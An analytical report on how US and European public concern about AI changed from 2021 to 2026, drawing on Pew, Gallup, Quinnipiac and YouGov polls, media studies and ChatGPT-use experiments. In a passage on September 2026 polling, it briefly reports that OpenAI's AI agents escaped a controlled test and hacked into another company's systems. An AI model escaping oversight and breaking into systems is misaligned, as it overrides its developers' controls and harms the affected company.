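| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
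| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose sharply in all four age groups between 2022 and 2023. After that, it rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The under-30s make up about a fifth of American adults, so their increase added between 2 and 3 points to the national figure. People aged 50 to 64 make up nearly a quarter, so their decrease subtracted about 3. Concern barely changed in the other two groups, so the national figure stayed roughly the same.

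Chance is unlikely to explain either the rise among people under 30 or the fall among those aged 50–64. If Pew reached 1,000 people under 30 in 2023 and 450 in 2026, and weighting doubled the variance, a 13-point rise would be a little over three standard errors. The 50–64 group is larger, so its fall is even harder to attribute to chance.

Pew's age groups don't contain the same people each year, as Gizmodo's *People From 50- to 61-Years-Old Are Reportedly the Least Freaked Out* (2026) points out. Between 2023 and 2026, about a fifth of the 50–64 group was replaced, as people who had been 62 to 64 left and people who had been 47 to 49 entered. In 2023, about 60% of people in the leavers' age range were more concerned, compared with 48% in the newcomers' range. If nobody had changed their mind, this turnover would have lowered the group's figure by about 2 points, so it doesn't explain the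 other 10 or so points of the decline.

The rise among young adults is the more trustworthy of the two movements because it also appears in responses to other questions. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, then 27%, then 36%, and 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over.

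The fall among people aged 50 to 64 has less support. Gallup reports that negative views of AI increased in all age groups between 2025 and 2026, when Pew recorded a 5-point drop in this group. They also became slightly more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs (69% in 2024, 72% in 2026). They may feel calmer about AI in their own lives as retirement approaches, but nobody has tested this.

Changes in opinion by party offset each other even more closely. From 2023 to 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Roser cites 2026 figures of 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats, which put each party 10 points from its 2023 level, in opposite directions.

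The best of the three explanations for why Pew's national figure stayed flat is that substantial shifts in opinion cancelled each other out. This gives little reason to think that launches caused those shifts. GPT-5 reached Republicans and Democrats on the same day. The split between them more likely stems from Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025, since people tend to be more relaxed about a technology when their own side governs. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

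Jobs are the most obvious explanation for young adults' growing concern about AI. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 62% to 75% in a single year in Gallup's. Launches could have contributed by showing people starting their careers that a chatbot can do junior office work. But under-30s' concern rose by 8 points in each of the last two years, which looks more like a response to accumulated experience than to any one product.

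### Polls taken around particular launches

The AIPI poll on GPT-4o is unusual because it was directly about a launch. AIPI surveyed 1,089 registered voters on 18 May 2024, five days after OpenAI presented the model. After watching videos of GPT-4o, 57% said it made them more worried about AI's growth, and 24% said it made them excited.

The questionnaire also mentioned that OpenAI had disbanded its team for long-term AI risk and that the team's departing head had complained of too few resources. AIPI's summary doesn't specify whether respondents learned this before or after answering the question about worry. If they learned it before, the 57% measures a reaction to both the demonstration and the news about the team, which most Americans never saw together.

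Even without the bad news, the question is flawed because it asks people to report how their own worry has changed. Someone who has disliked AI for years will readily agree that the latest product makes her more worried. AIPI could have avoided this at almost no extra cost by showing the videos to a random half of the sample and asking everyone how worried they were.

AIPI's poll of 1,089 people was also only about as precise as a simple random sample of 355, evidently because the responses were heavily weighted. AIPI gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, while a simple random sample of 1,089 would have one of about 3. The poll is still precise enough to establish that the worried outnumbered the excited in this sample.

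AIPI describes its purpose as demonstrating that the public has "valid concerns" about AI and using opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". That is a reason to check carefully what respondents heard before each question, though it doesn't make the numbers false. The poll measured how voters reacted after a pollster showed them a demonstration and told them some unflattering things about the company, so it can't show that the launch made the country more worried. Three months later, the share of people Pew classed as "more concerned" was 51%, one point lower than the year before. Both results could be right if most of the people GPT-4o worried were already in that group.

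For the other launches, general polls whose dates happen to fall nearby are a rough substitute:

- **DeepSeek R1, January 2025.** Pew's figure was 51% the previous August and 50% the following June. Ten months is a long gap, and a brief scare would have left no trace.
- **ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025.** Users flooded social media with photographs redrawn as cartoons. YouGov (2025) found that between March and June, concern that AI might end the human race rose from 37% to 43%, and more people came to expect a negative effect on society. Fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Cartoon portraits seem an unlikely cause of a fear of extinction.
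- **GPT-5, August 2025.** A week after the launch, 36% of Americans thought that AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits and 25% thought the reverse, according to another YouGov (2025) survey. A single reading says nothing about change.
- **Sora, September 2025, and the Grok scandal.** Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. YouGov (2026) found in mid-February that views of AI's effect on the economy hadn't changed significantly since early September. This is weak evidence, because fake videos and abusive images have little to do with the economy.
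- **Claude Mythos, spring 2026.** At about the time that Anthropic's model appeared, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54% and "concerned" second with 47%. This too is a single reading.
- **GPT-6, October 2026.** Ipsos began interviewing for ABC News and the *Washington Post* on 9 October, just as free users were getting the model. It found that 57% thought AI bad for society and 42% thought it good, as Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports. Few respondents can have spent much time with GPT-6 by then.

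None of these polls shows a launch moving opinion, but none could have ruled out a modest effect. A useful study would need to survey large samples shortly before and after a launch, and ask about the harm that the product might cause.

### Did launches or other events sour opinion in 2025 and 2026?

The repeated questions of the past two years give a mixed picture. The table shows the negative answer to each.

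| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in your daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
| Quinnipiac: same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
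| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |

The 11-point rise in the Quinnipiac University Poll's series is the largest, and it is too big to be due to chance. Much of it seems to come from undecided people who, on balance, became negative. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

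GPT-5 and Sora both came out between those two surveys, so launches may have moved opinion, but fears about work may have too. Over the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, from 56% to 70%, which is more than the rise in expected harm. The share who thought that AI would do more harm than good in education rose by 10 points. Neither increase is evidence that a particular product or incident changed opinion. By 2026 many parents and teachers had spent three school years with chatbots, so they could have formed their views without a launch.

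Disputes over data centres also grew during this period. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. By October, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, according to Political Wire. This opposition need not result from consumer AI launches, since people can object to a nearby data centre without ever having used ChatGPT.

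Quinnipiac's harm figure slipped from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "little changed". If the September sample was about as large as the 1,397 people in March, a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Opinion should have soured again over this period if it simply followed the news about AI. Those months brought ChatGPT's health feature and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher left Anthropic over the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

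Other polls taken that month suggested growing alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats interviewed on 18–21 September called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap between the parties is much wider than the one Pew found in June, though the questions differ.

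YouGov's earlier polls are weak evidence of a steady decline in opinion, because each asked a different question. In August 2025, 36% took a negative view when asked to weigh AI's benefits to society against its drawbacks. In the survey that YouGov (2026) ran from 18 February to 1 March 2026, 43% took a negative view of AI's effects on society so far. In May, 51% were pessimistic about its long-term effects, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's repeated question about human extinction is better evidence of growing worry, but the rise came in spring 2025, long before the summer's incidents.

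The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September produced the headline *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The new high was 3 points above the figure a month earlier, in a series that had begun only in March. With samples of about 1,277 people, that rise is not statistically significant. Half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

The polls may not contradict each other. Quinnipiac's question is about people's day-to-day lives, and an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers during a test doesn't affect most people's day. The summer's incidents may have made people think AI a more serious risk to society than they did in spring, without much changing how much harm they expect to themselves.

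There is some evidence that the warnings reached a large audience. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, although people probably overstate how closely they follow the news.

Incidents and warnings therefore fit the reports of rising concern in September 2026 somewhat better than launches do, and worries about jobs and electricity fit the souring of opinion in 2025 somewhat better than GPT-5 or Sora. Both inferences are weak. Quinnipiac has asked its question three times, and both intervals between polls contained launches as well as other bad news. With so many events, it is easy to find one that matches a rise after seeing the figures. The causes also overlap, since people fear for their jobs partly because of what the products can do.

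Data centres offer a better test than national trends because, unlike product launches, they are local. A pollster could compare counties where a company has announced a new data centre with similar counties that have had no such announcement, before and after the news. If concern about AI rose only near the sites, no product launch could explain the difference.

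## What happened in the news and on social media after launches?

Few Americans had used a chatbot when concern about AI rose in 2023, so the media are an obvious possible cause. Research on the media measures three things that people easily confuse: how much is published about AI, how negative it is, and whether it changes people's opinions. A newspaper can publish six times as many articles about AI without the articles becoming more negative, and negative articles may not change readers' opinions. Nearly all of this research is about ChatGPT.

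### How much people said, and for how long

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses 5,846 articles that mention AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They come from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

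Even sixfold may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. But coverage also roughly tripled at BuzzFeed, which had written about AI before the launch, so there was clearly a large increase. The second period runs to 31 May 2023 and includes the release of GPT-4, the open letter and Hinton's departure from Google, so not all of the increase was about the launch.

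On Twitter, new people kept joining the discussion of ChatGPT for weeks after its launch. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that about a fifth of the 1.6 million people who tweeted about ChatGPT by 1 February 2023 had joined in during the first 12 days, roughly the share expected if people had joined at a steady rate over the nine weeks. Among users whose job and country the researchers could identify, half first tweeted about ChatGPT more than 35 days after the launch. The number of tweets dropped in mid-December and recovered in January, after news of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT.

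A second study of Twitter also suggests that activity came in repeated bursts. According to Hedrih (2024), in *AI revolution or ethical dilemma?*, Reuben Ng and Ting Yu Joanne Chow counted 23 peaks in 4.2 million English-language tweets from the first three months after ChatGPT's launch, or about one every four days. The first peak came five days after the launch. Later ones concerned bias, university work and whether using ChatGPT was morally acceptable.

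Over a longer period, attention did decline. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) found in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* that Dutch news coverage of ChatGPT increased in early 2023 and then gradually decreased. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 news articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the launch, and describes an early period driven by novelty, followed by a steadier one.

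Particular worries can fade much faster than interest in the technology. *Last Week with ChatGPT* counted Chinese users' posts on Weibo before and after GPT-4's release. Converted to daily averages, its counts show that posts mentioning ChatGPT and cheating fell from about 15 a day in the 15 weeks before the release to fewer than three a day in the seven weeks after it. Posts mentioning ChatGPT and artificial intelligence hardly declined, from 334 a day to 323, and posts about ChatGPT and the law more than doubled.

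Web searches would be a better measure of how fast curiosity fades, because people search without an audience in mind. Google searches for ChatGPT and AI jumped right after the launch, and Ryazanov and colleagues note that the number of news articles followed the same pattern, but they don't estimate a rate of decline. That rate would also be hard to estimate from ChatGPT, because Microsoft, Google or OpenAI itself gave people a new reason to search before interest in the launch could fade. The decline would be easier to measure for a product with no follow-up, but probably few people would have cared about such a product.

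### Did the news become more alarming?

Ryazanov and colleagues measured alarm with software that labels phrases by the kind of situation they describe, such as warning somebody or being at risk. They ran it on the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in the articles they studied. The share of articles with at least one phrase about danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

Most of that rise could have occurred without any change in tone. The average article contained about 19% more labelled phrases after the launch, and longer discussions of AI are more likely to mention a danger. Even if each phrase had been as likely as before to concern danger, the share of articles mentioning danger would have risen to about 43%, on the rough assumption that phrases are independent of each other. The share of all labelled phrases that concern danger is a better measure because it does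 not depend on article length. It rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%, while warnings tripled as a share of all phrases.

AI's role in these sentences changed more than the number of sentences did. Two researchers read 200 sentences about danger for each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged that it was in 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was helping to prevent some harm, or its role was unclear or balanced. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and abuse, for which ChatGPT offered obvious new possibilities. Vague references to the "risks" or "dangers" of AI also roughly doubled.

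Talk of extreme outcomes grew only in proportion to AI coverage overall. About 1.9% of AI articles mentioned artificial general intelligence both before and after the launch, and the share of phrases about catastrophe did not change significantly. But the number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100, so someone who read the news in general would have seen the idea nearly seven times as often. The collection ended one day after AI executives and scientists published their statement on extinction, so it misses the coverage that followed.

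The balance was similar in Swedish opinion pages. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Eleven argued mainly about long-term risk, defined as hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 were about present risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 32 made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's launch, articles about present risks increased most, while those about long-term risk increased more modestly.

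Very few people wrote the eleven articles about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. No politicians, non-profit representatives or university computer scientists wrote any. In a country of ten million people, one energetic professor can noticeably change how often newspapers discuss human extinction, whether or not a product has just launched.

### How the tone can sour when nobody changes their mind

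Suppose that 80 programmers and 20 novelists tweet about ChatGPT in its first week. Each programmer's tweets score +0.5 on a scale from −1 (hostile) to +1 (enthusiastic), and each novelist's score −0.5. Six weeks later, the same people are tweeting as before, but 100 more novelists have joined them.

| | First week | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, at +0.5 each | 80 | 80 |
| Novelists, at −0.5 each | 20 | 120 |
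| Average score | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The average has gone from friendly to slightly hostile, even though nobody has changed their mind. It could fall even if everyone had grown fonder of ChatGPT. If the programmers' score had risen to +0.6 and the novelists' to −0.4, the average six weeks later would be zero, still well below where it began.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a language model to classify 3.8 million tweets by their stance towards ChatGPT, and 51% were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative. They also inferred users' jobs from their profiles and looked up the skills each job requires in an American database of occupations. People whose jobs demand more programming joined the discussion earlier, while people whose jobs demand more writing joined later and were less positive. Many of the critics joined at particular moments. For example, after a user boasted on 10 December of having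 made a children's book with AI tools, writers, editors and art directors responded with many angry tweets.

The differences are real but small. With each additional point on the database's scale of writing skill, the odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral fell by about 10%, and with each point of mathematical skill they rose by about 9%. At any given time, people were about 10% more likely to post their first tweet for each point of programming skill and 3% less likely for each point of writing skill.

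Users who joined later were more negative on average, which is the most direct evidence for a composition effect. Each day later that a user first tweeted, their average stance was 0.001 lower on a scale from −1 to +1. Over nine weeks this adds up to about 0.06, equivalent to three in every hundred users being negative instead of positive. The true difference could be somewhat larger because the published coefficient is rounded.

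This doesn't quite establish that the newcomers were a different kind of person. The average for someone who joined in late January includes only tweets from late January, while the average for someone who joined in December also includes tweets from December. If everybody had become more negative about ChatGPT in January, late joiners would have had lower averages too. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the same users' December and January tweets, but the researchers based their conclusion on a comparison of early and late joiners.

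One of the study's results conflicts with the idea that new users made the discussion more critical. Users in more individualist countries joined earlier and were more negative, so the arrival of people from less individualist countries should have made the discussion friendlier. A change in who was posting is still the most natural explanation for the results on occupation, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that it explains most of the growing criticism.

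The tone on Twitter may not have soured overall. Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which negative sentiment about ChatGPT declined over time. *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (Leiter, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different composition effect, in the subjects people tweeted about. Tweets about business and technology, which were seldom negative, became more common, while tweets about news and social concerns, which were negative most often, became rarer. Both changes would make the average tweet more positive even if the tone on each subject stayed the same.

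Studies of AI in general find much more negative sentiment than studies of ChatGPT. *AI in the Public Eye* (2025) found that 46% of 133,004 social media posts about AI were negative and only 15% positive. The two studies used different classifiers and covered different subjects, so the difference doesn't show that opinion fell sharply after the launch. In more recent figures, Infegy, a company that sells social media analysis, reports that sentiment about OpenAI turned sharply negative from late 2024, largely because of disputes over copyright. Those disputes may have changed people's minds or brought artists and publishers into the conversation.

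### Can a comparison group solve the problem?

Alam and Escobari (2024), in *Projecting the Sentiment Shift towards AI*, reached a gloomier conclusion about ChatGPT's launch. They used tweets from July 2022 to March 2023 and found that negative emotion about AI increased significantly after the launch, with fears about jobs and ethics among the main themes. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that it did not affect:

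effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

If angry words rose by 5 points in tweets about AI, and by 2 points in the comparison tweets because of Twitter's new owner, the estimated effect of the launch would be 3 points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch.

How much the result means therefore depends on the comparison group, which the abstract of this short conference paper does not name. Tweets about another technology, such as electric cars, would be a reasonable choice. Subtracting the change in those tweets would remove shifts in the general mood on Twitter, but none of the effect of new people tweeting about AI. Before November 2022, most people who tweeted about AI had a special interest in it. By January, they included teachers, novelists and students, while the people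 who tweeted about electric cars were probably much the same as before.

Negative emotion may have increased after the launch because sceptics joined the discussion late. Only following the same accounts over time would rule this out, and it is unclear from the abstract, which refers to "individuals' emotional shifts", whether the same individuals tweeted about AI both before and after the launch. The study period also runs to March 2023, so even if people did change their minds, they might have been reacting to later events.

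In *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024) followed a nearly fixed group of 4,071 journalists at 18 large American news organisations. They collected 959,380 of the journalists' tweets from the two months before and after ChatGPT's launch, and their model allowed for each journalist's usual tone. After the launch, the journalists used more positive language and had a less negative tone, which the researchers interpret as early optimism about ChatGPT.

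This interpretation is hard to accept because the tweets covered everything the journalists wrote about, not only AI. The two months before the launch included the midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which alarmed many reporters, and the two months after it included Christmas and New Year. The researchers adjusted for religious and holiday words and for the general mood on Twitter. These adjustments help with the season, and the study avoids most of the composition problem, but it doesn't separate tweets about AI from the rest.

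### Did the coverage change its readers' minds?

Dubèl and colleagues combined a panel survey in the Netherlands with an analysis of newspaper coverage at the time. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT had set off a "moral panic", the sociological term for a short burst of exaggerated alarm about a threat to society. The news media usually have a leading role in theories of moral panic, but few studies have measured coverage and opinion together.

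One study examined 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news titles published in print and online between January and October 2023. Software classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. Over the ten months, the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two survey questions in the table, each on a scale from 1 to 7. On the final question, 1 means ChatGPT will make society worse and 7 means it will make society better.

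| Interviews in 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of its effect on society | Worse or better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January/February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March/April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July/August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September/October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

To connect the articles with the survey, the researchers estimated how much coverage each person had probably seen. In the first wave of the panel, respondents reported how many days a week they read each outlet. For each survey, the researchers multiplied those days by the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results across outlets. For example, someone who reads a newspaper with 10 such articles five days a week and a news site with five such articles two days a week scores 5 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 60.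 The researchers then took the logarithm so that a few heavy readers would not dominate the results. To measure exposure to negative or positive coverage, they also multiplied by the tone of each outlet's articles.

Dutch people with more exposure to news coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it by the previous survey, the predicted share who had since heard of it was 54% for people one standard deviation above average exposure and 45% for people one standard deviation below. The difference holds after adjusting for age, education, digital skills, television news and use of social media. But exposure to more negative coverage did not lead people to judge ChatGPT's effect on society significantly worse.

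Dubèl and colleagues also report that views of ChatGPT's effect became slightly more positive over time. The averages in the table suggest instead that views were almost the same in the autumn as in the winter, with a dip in between. Their model accounts for each person's previous answer, so it can only start with the second survey in the table, which was the low point.

The dip came around the time of GPT-4 and the open letter. Between the first two surveys, people came to expect a larger and worse effect on society. The dip may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings, since about 180 of those who did so in the second survey had only just heard of ChatGPT. But to account for the whole dip, these newcomers would have had to rate ChatGPT about 2.4 out of 7 on average, so some people who already knew of it had probably become more negative too. By July their mood had largely recovered.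 The survey can't show what caused the dip, but polls taken a year apart would miss a brief scare like this.

The study asked respondents about their reading habits only once, and people are poor judges of how often they read the news. Newspaper readers may also have skipped the articles about ChatGPT. Errors like these tend to hide real effects, although the measure was still accurate enough to predict who would learn of ChatGPT. That may be partly because people who read several newspapers are curious about new things in general.

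More than a third of the respondents dropped out between the first survey in the table and the last. If people with little interest in technology were the most likely to leave, the 88% figure is too high. The respondents also came from an online panel, not a random sample. They answered questions about ChatGPT only after its launch, so the survey could not have detected a fall from the 2022 level, such as the one researchers found in Switzerland.

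The finding that tone had no effect also comes from a year when Dutch coverage was fairly calm. It suggests that a somewhat more critical newspaper did not make its readers more critical of ChatGPT. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how readers would respond to months of truly alarming coverage, because they found no panic to study.

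## Does using an AI product make people more or less worried?

Reading about ChatGPT taught Dutch newspaper readers that it existed but did little to change their opinion of it. A launch also lets people try the product, which could make them more or less worried. A translator may be alarmed to learn that a chatbot can translate a contract in a minute when it would take her a morning. After a month of correcting its mistakes, she may have gotten used to it and think of it as a better dictionary.

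If familiarity with AI calms people more than its new abilities alarm them, public concern could fall even as AI becomes more powerful. Public concern would then be a poor guide to what AI can do.

### What half an hour with ChatGPT did

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. They randomly assigned 504 to do three short work tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do them without it. The tasks were to improve a harsh, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judge two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI.

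| Statement | Likely or agree, without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| I will lose my job because I'm not good enough with new technology | 9% | +0.2 (± 3.5) |
| AI or other technology will replace my job | 19% | −2.7 (± 4.7) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 (± 5.7) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 (± 6.1) |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 (± 5.9) |
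| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 (± 6.1) |

Using ChatGPT didn't significantly change people's fears for their own jobs, but it improved their view of AI on all four general questions. The researchers had publicly registered in advance a prediction that users would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

The users also became more supportive of government-provided training. On a five-point scale, their support was 0.21 points higher than the other group's average of 4.13. Support for a job guarantee and for helping the unemployed rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, but neither rise was significant at the 5% level. The 2025 version of the paper, by Haslberger and colleagues, therefore emphasises policies that help people back into work.

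These three results are consistent because the questions concern different people. Someone can expect ChatGPT to make her own work easier, think AI is good for society overall, and still want the government to retrain a colleague who might lose their job to it. The researchers call this a "sociotropic" response, meaning that people judge a policy by its effects on society, not only on themselves.

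That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't register it in advance, and some of their other results don't fit it well. At the end of the survey, participants wrote in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and government help and slightly more about the limitations of AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect from people newly worried about their colleagues. The extra support for training also came entirely from men, and women who had used ChatGPT became less supportive of help for the unemployed. A simpler possibility is that people who had just found a tool useful wanted lessons in it, since the survey asked about training "for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills", which includes the participants themselves.

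The results also differed by education. Among people without a degree, 6% of those without ChatGPT feared losing their job for lack of technological skill, compared with 14% of those with it. Among graduates, the share was 11% without ChatGPT and 8% with it. Only about 210 participants had no degree, so the difference in that group comes from a handful of people's answers. But it makes sense that a capable tool would worry people who doubt they can keep up with it.

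All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts. Only 16% of the 34,211 people surveyed by the polling company YouGov that spring had one. Two thirds of the participants were men. While 23% said they never used their account, and only 30% used it every week, all had been curious enough to sign up. The experiment therefore can't show how a half-hour with ChatGPT would affect someone who had avoided it.

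### The first encounter and the following weeks

An earlier experiment included more first-time users. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and managers, in January and February 2023. They gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT for a writing task. In that half, 68% had never used ChatGPT and 30% had never heard of it.

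Access to ChatGPT made these people both more concerned and more excited about AI's future effects on their occupations. Their overall optimism rose slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations. Most of this change would not have shown up in answers to Pew's question, in which respondents weigh one feeling against the other.

In a follow-up survey two weeks later, the groups no longer differed in attitude, and they still didn't after two months. But by then, 42% of those who had received access to ChatGPT had used it in their job in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. Noy and Zhang conclude that the change in attitudes was a short-lived reaction to a first experience. It's also possible that the comparison group caught up, since many of its members had encountered ChatGPT on their own in the meantime.

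The two experiments suggest that concern rises only when people first use an AI product. It rose among professionals who were mostly new to ChatGPT but not among account holders six months later. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and recruited different kinds of people. The 10-point fall in the share who saw a threat to humanity may also have been brief, since the British researchers measured opinions only immediately after the tasks.

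### Danish users made up their minds

A Danish study followed people for much longer, though without random assignment. It asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. The first round came before ChatGPT's launch, which is rare for such surveys. In that round, 2,236 people, or nearly 38%, were unsure, including those who had never heard of AI. By 2024, 1,195 had used ChatGPT, but only 155 used it often.

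Among the people who had been unsure, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT came to see more benefit than risk, compared with 14% of those who didn't use it. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the sample to resemble the population of the region. The odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying unsure were then 3.2 times as high for users, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 4.4. (An odds ratio usually looks more impressive than the percentages behind it, which here differ by a factor of two.)

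Across the whole group, the share who saw more benefit than risk fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who saw more risk than benefit doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more negative, but the change was smaller among users.

In the detailed results, using ChatGPT was associated with making up one's mind about AI, more often in favour of it than against it, rather than simply with being reassured. People who already had an opinion in 2022 didn't become noticeably more positive or more sceptical if they used ChatGPT, but they were less likely to become unsure. Without the weighting, unsure people who used ChatGPT also had 2.35 times the odds of coming to see more risk than benefit, compared with unsure people who didn't use it.

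Even this link may not be causal, because people don't take up ChatGPT at random. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 62% of its future users already saw more benefit than risk in medical AI, compared with 35% of the others. The future users were also younger, better educated and more often men. *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities Among Workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found a similar pattern among Danish workers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and users already earned slightly more than other workers before its release.

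Statistical adjustment can account for age and education, but the study did not measure curiosity about technology. For example, two pensioners may both have been unsure about AI in 2022, and one may then have started listening to podcasts that persuaded him of its benefits and led him to try ChatGPT. The 2024 survey asked about use and opinion at the same time, so the order of events is also uncertain, and some people may have tried ChatGPT because they had already become more positive about AI. The participants were also unusual in that about half had diabetes and their average age was around 65.

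### Use rose and opinion didn't improve

Public opinion about AI did not improve as use spread, though it should have if use reassures people. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between February 2025 and October 2026, but over roughly the same period Pew's measure of Americans' concern hardly changed and Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* also reports that more people use chatbots while opinion leans towards seeing AI as a risk.

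These trends are compatible with a calming effect on each user, as simple arithmetic shows:

change in national concern = B − (r × u)

Using AI can make people less worried even while national concern rises. Suppose that use lowers concern by 10 points among people who take it up, as much as the biggest effect in the British experiment, and that the share of the population using AI grows by 30 percentage points. Use then lowers national concern by only 3 points (10 × 0.3). If news, layoffs and other causes raise concern across the public by more than 3 points, national concern will still rise, and in 2023 it rose by far more than that. In the Danish panel, opinion worsened among both users and non-users, but less among users.

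This explanation fits young Americans less well. They are keen users of chatbots, so they should have been the most reassured, yet more than half are now more concerned than excited. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Either something else, most likely jobs, worried them a great deal, or using AI is no longer reassuring.

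A commentator argues in CleanTechnica's *With Wider Use the Dangers of AI Become Apparent to More People* (2026) that feelings are souring "even among daily users" because regular use exposes the technology's shortcomings, while companies adopt it hoping to avoid hiring early-career workers. He offers no measurements. If daily users have become more negative as a group, part of the reason may be that the group's makeup has changed. The first daily users chose AI because they liked it, and many later ones use it because their employer or their classmates do.

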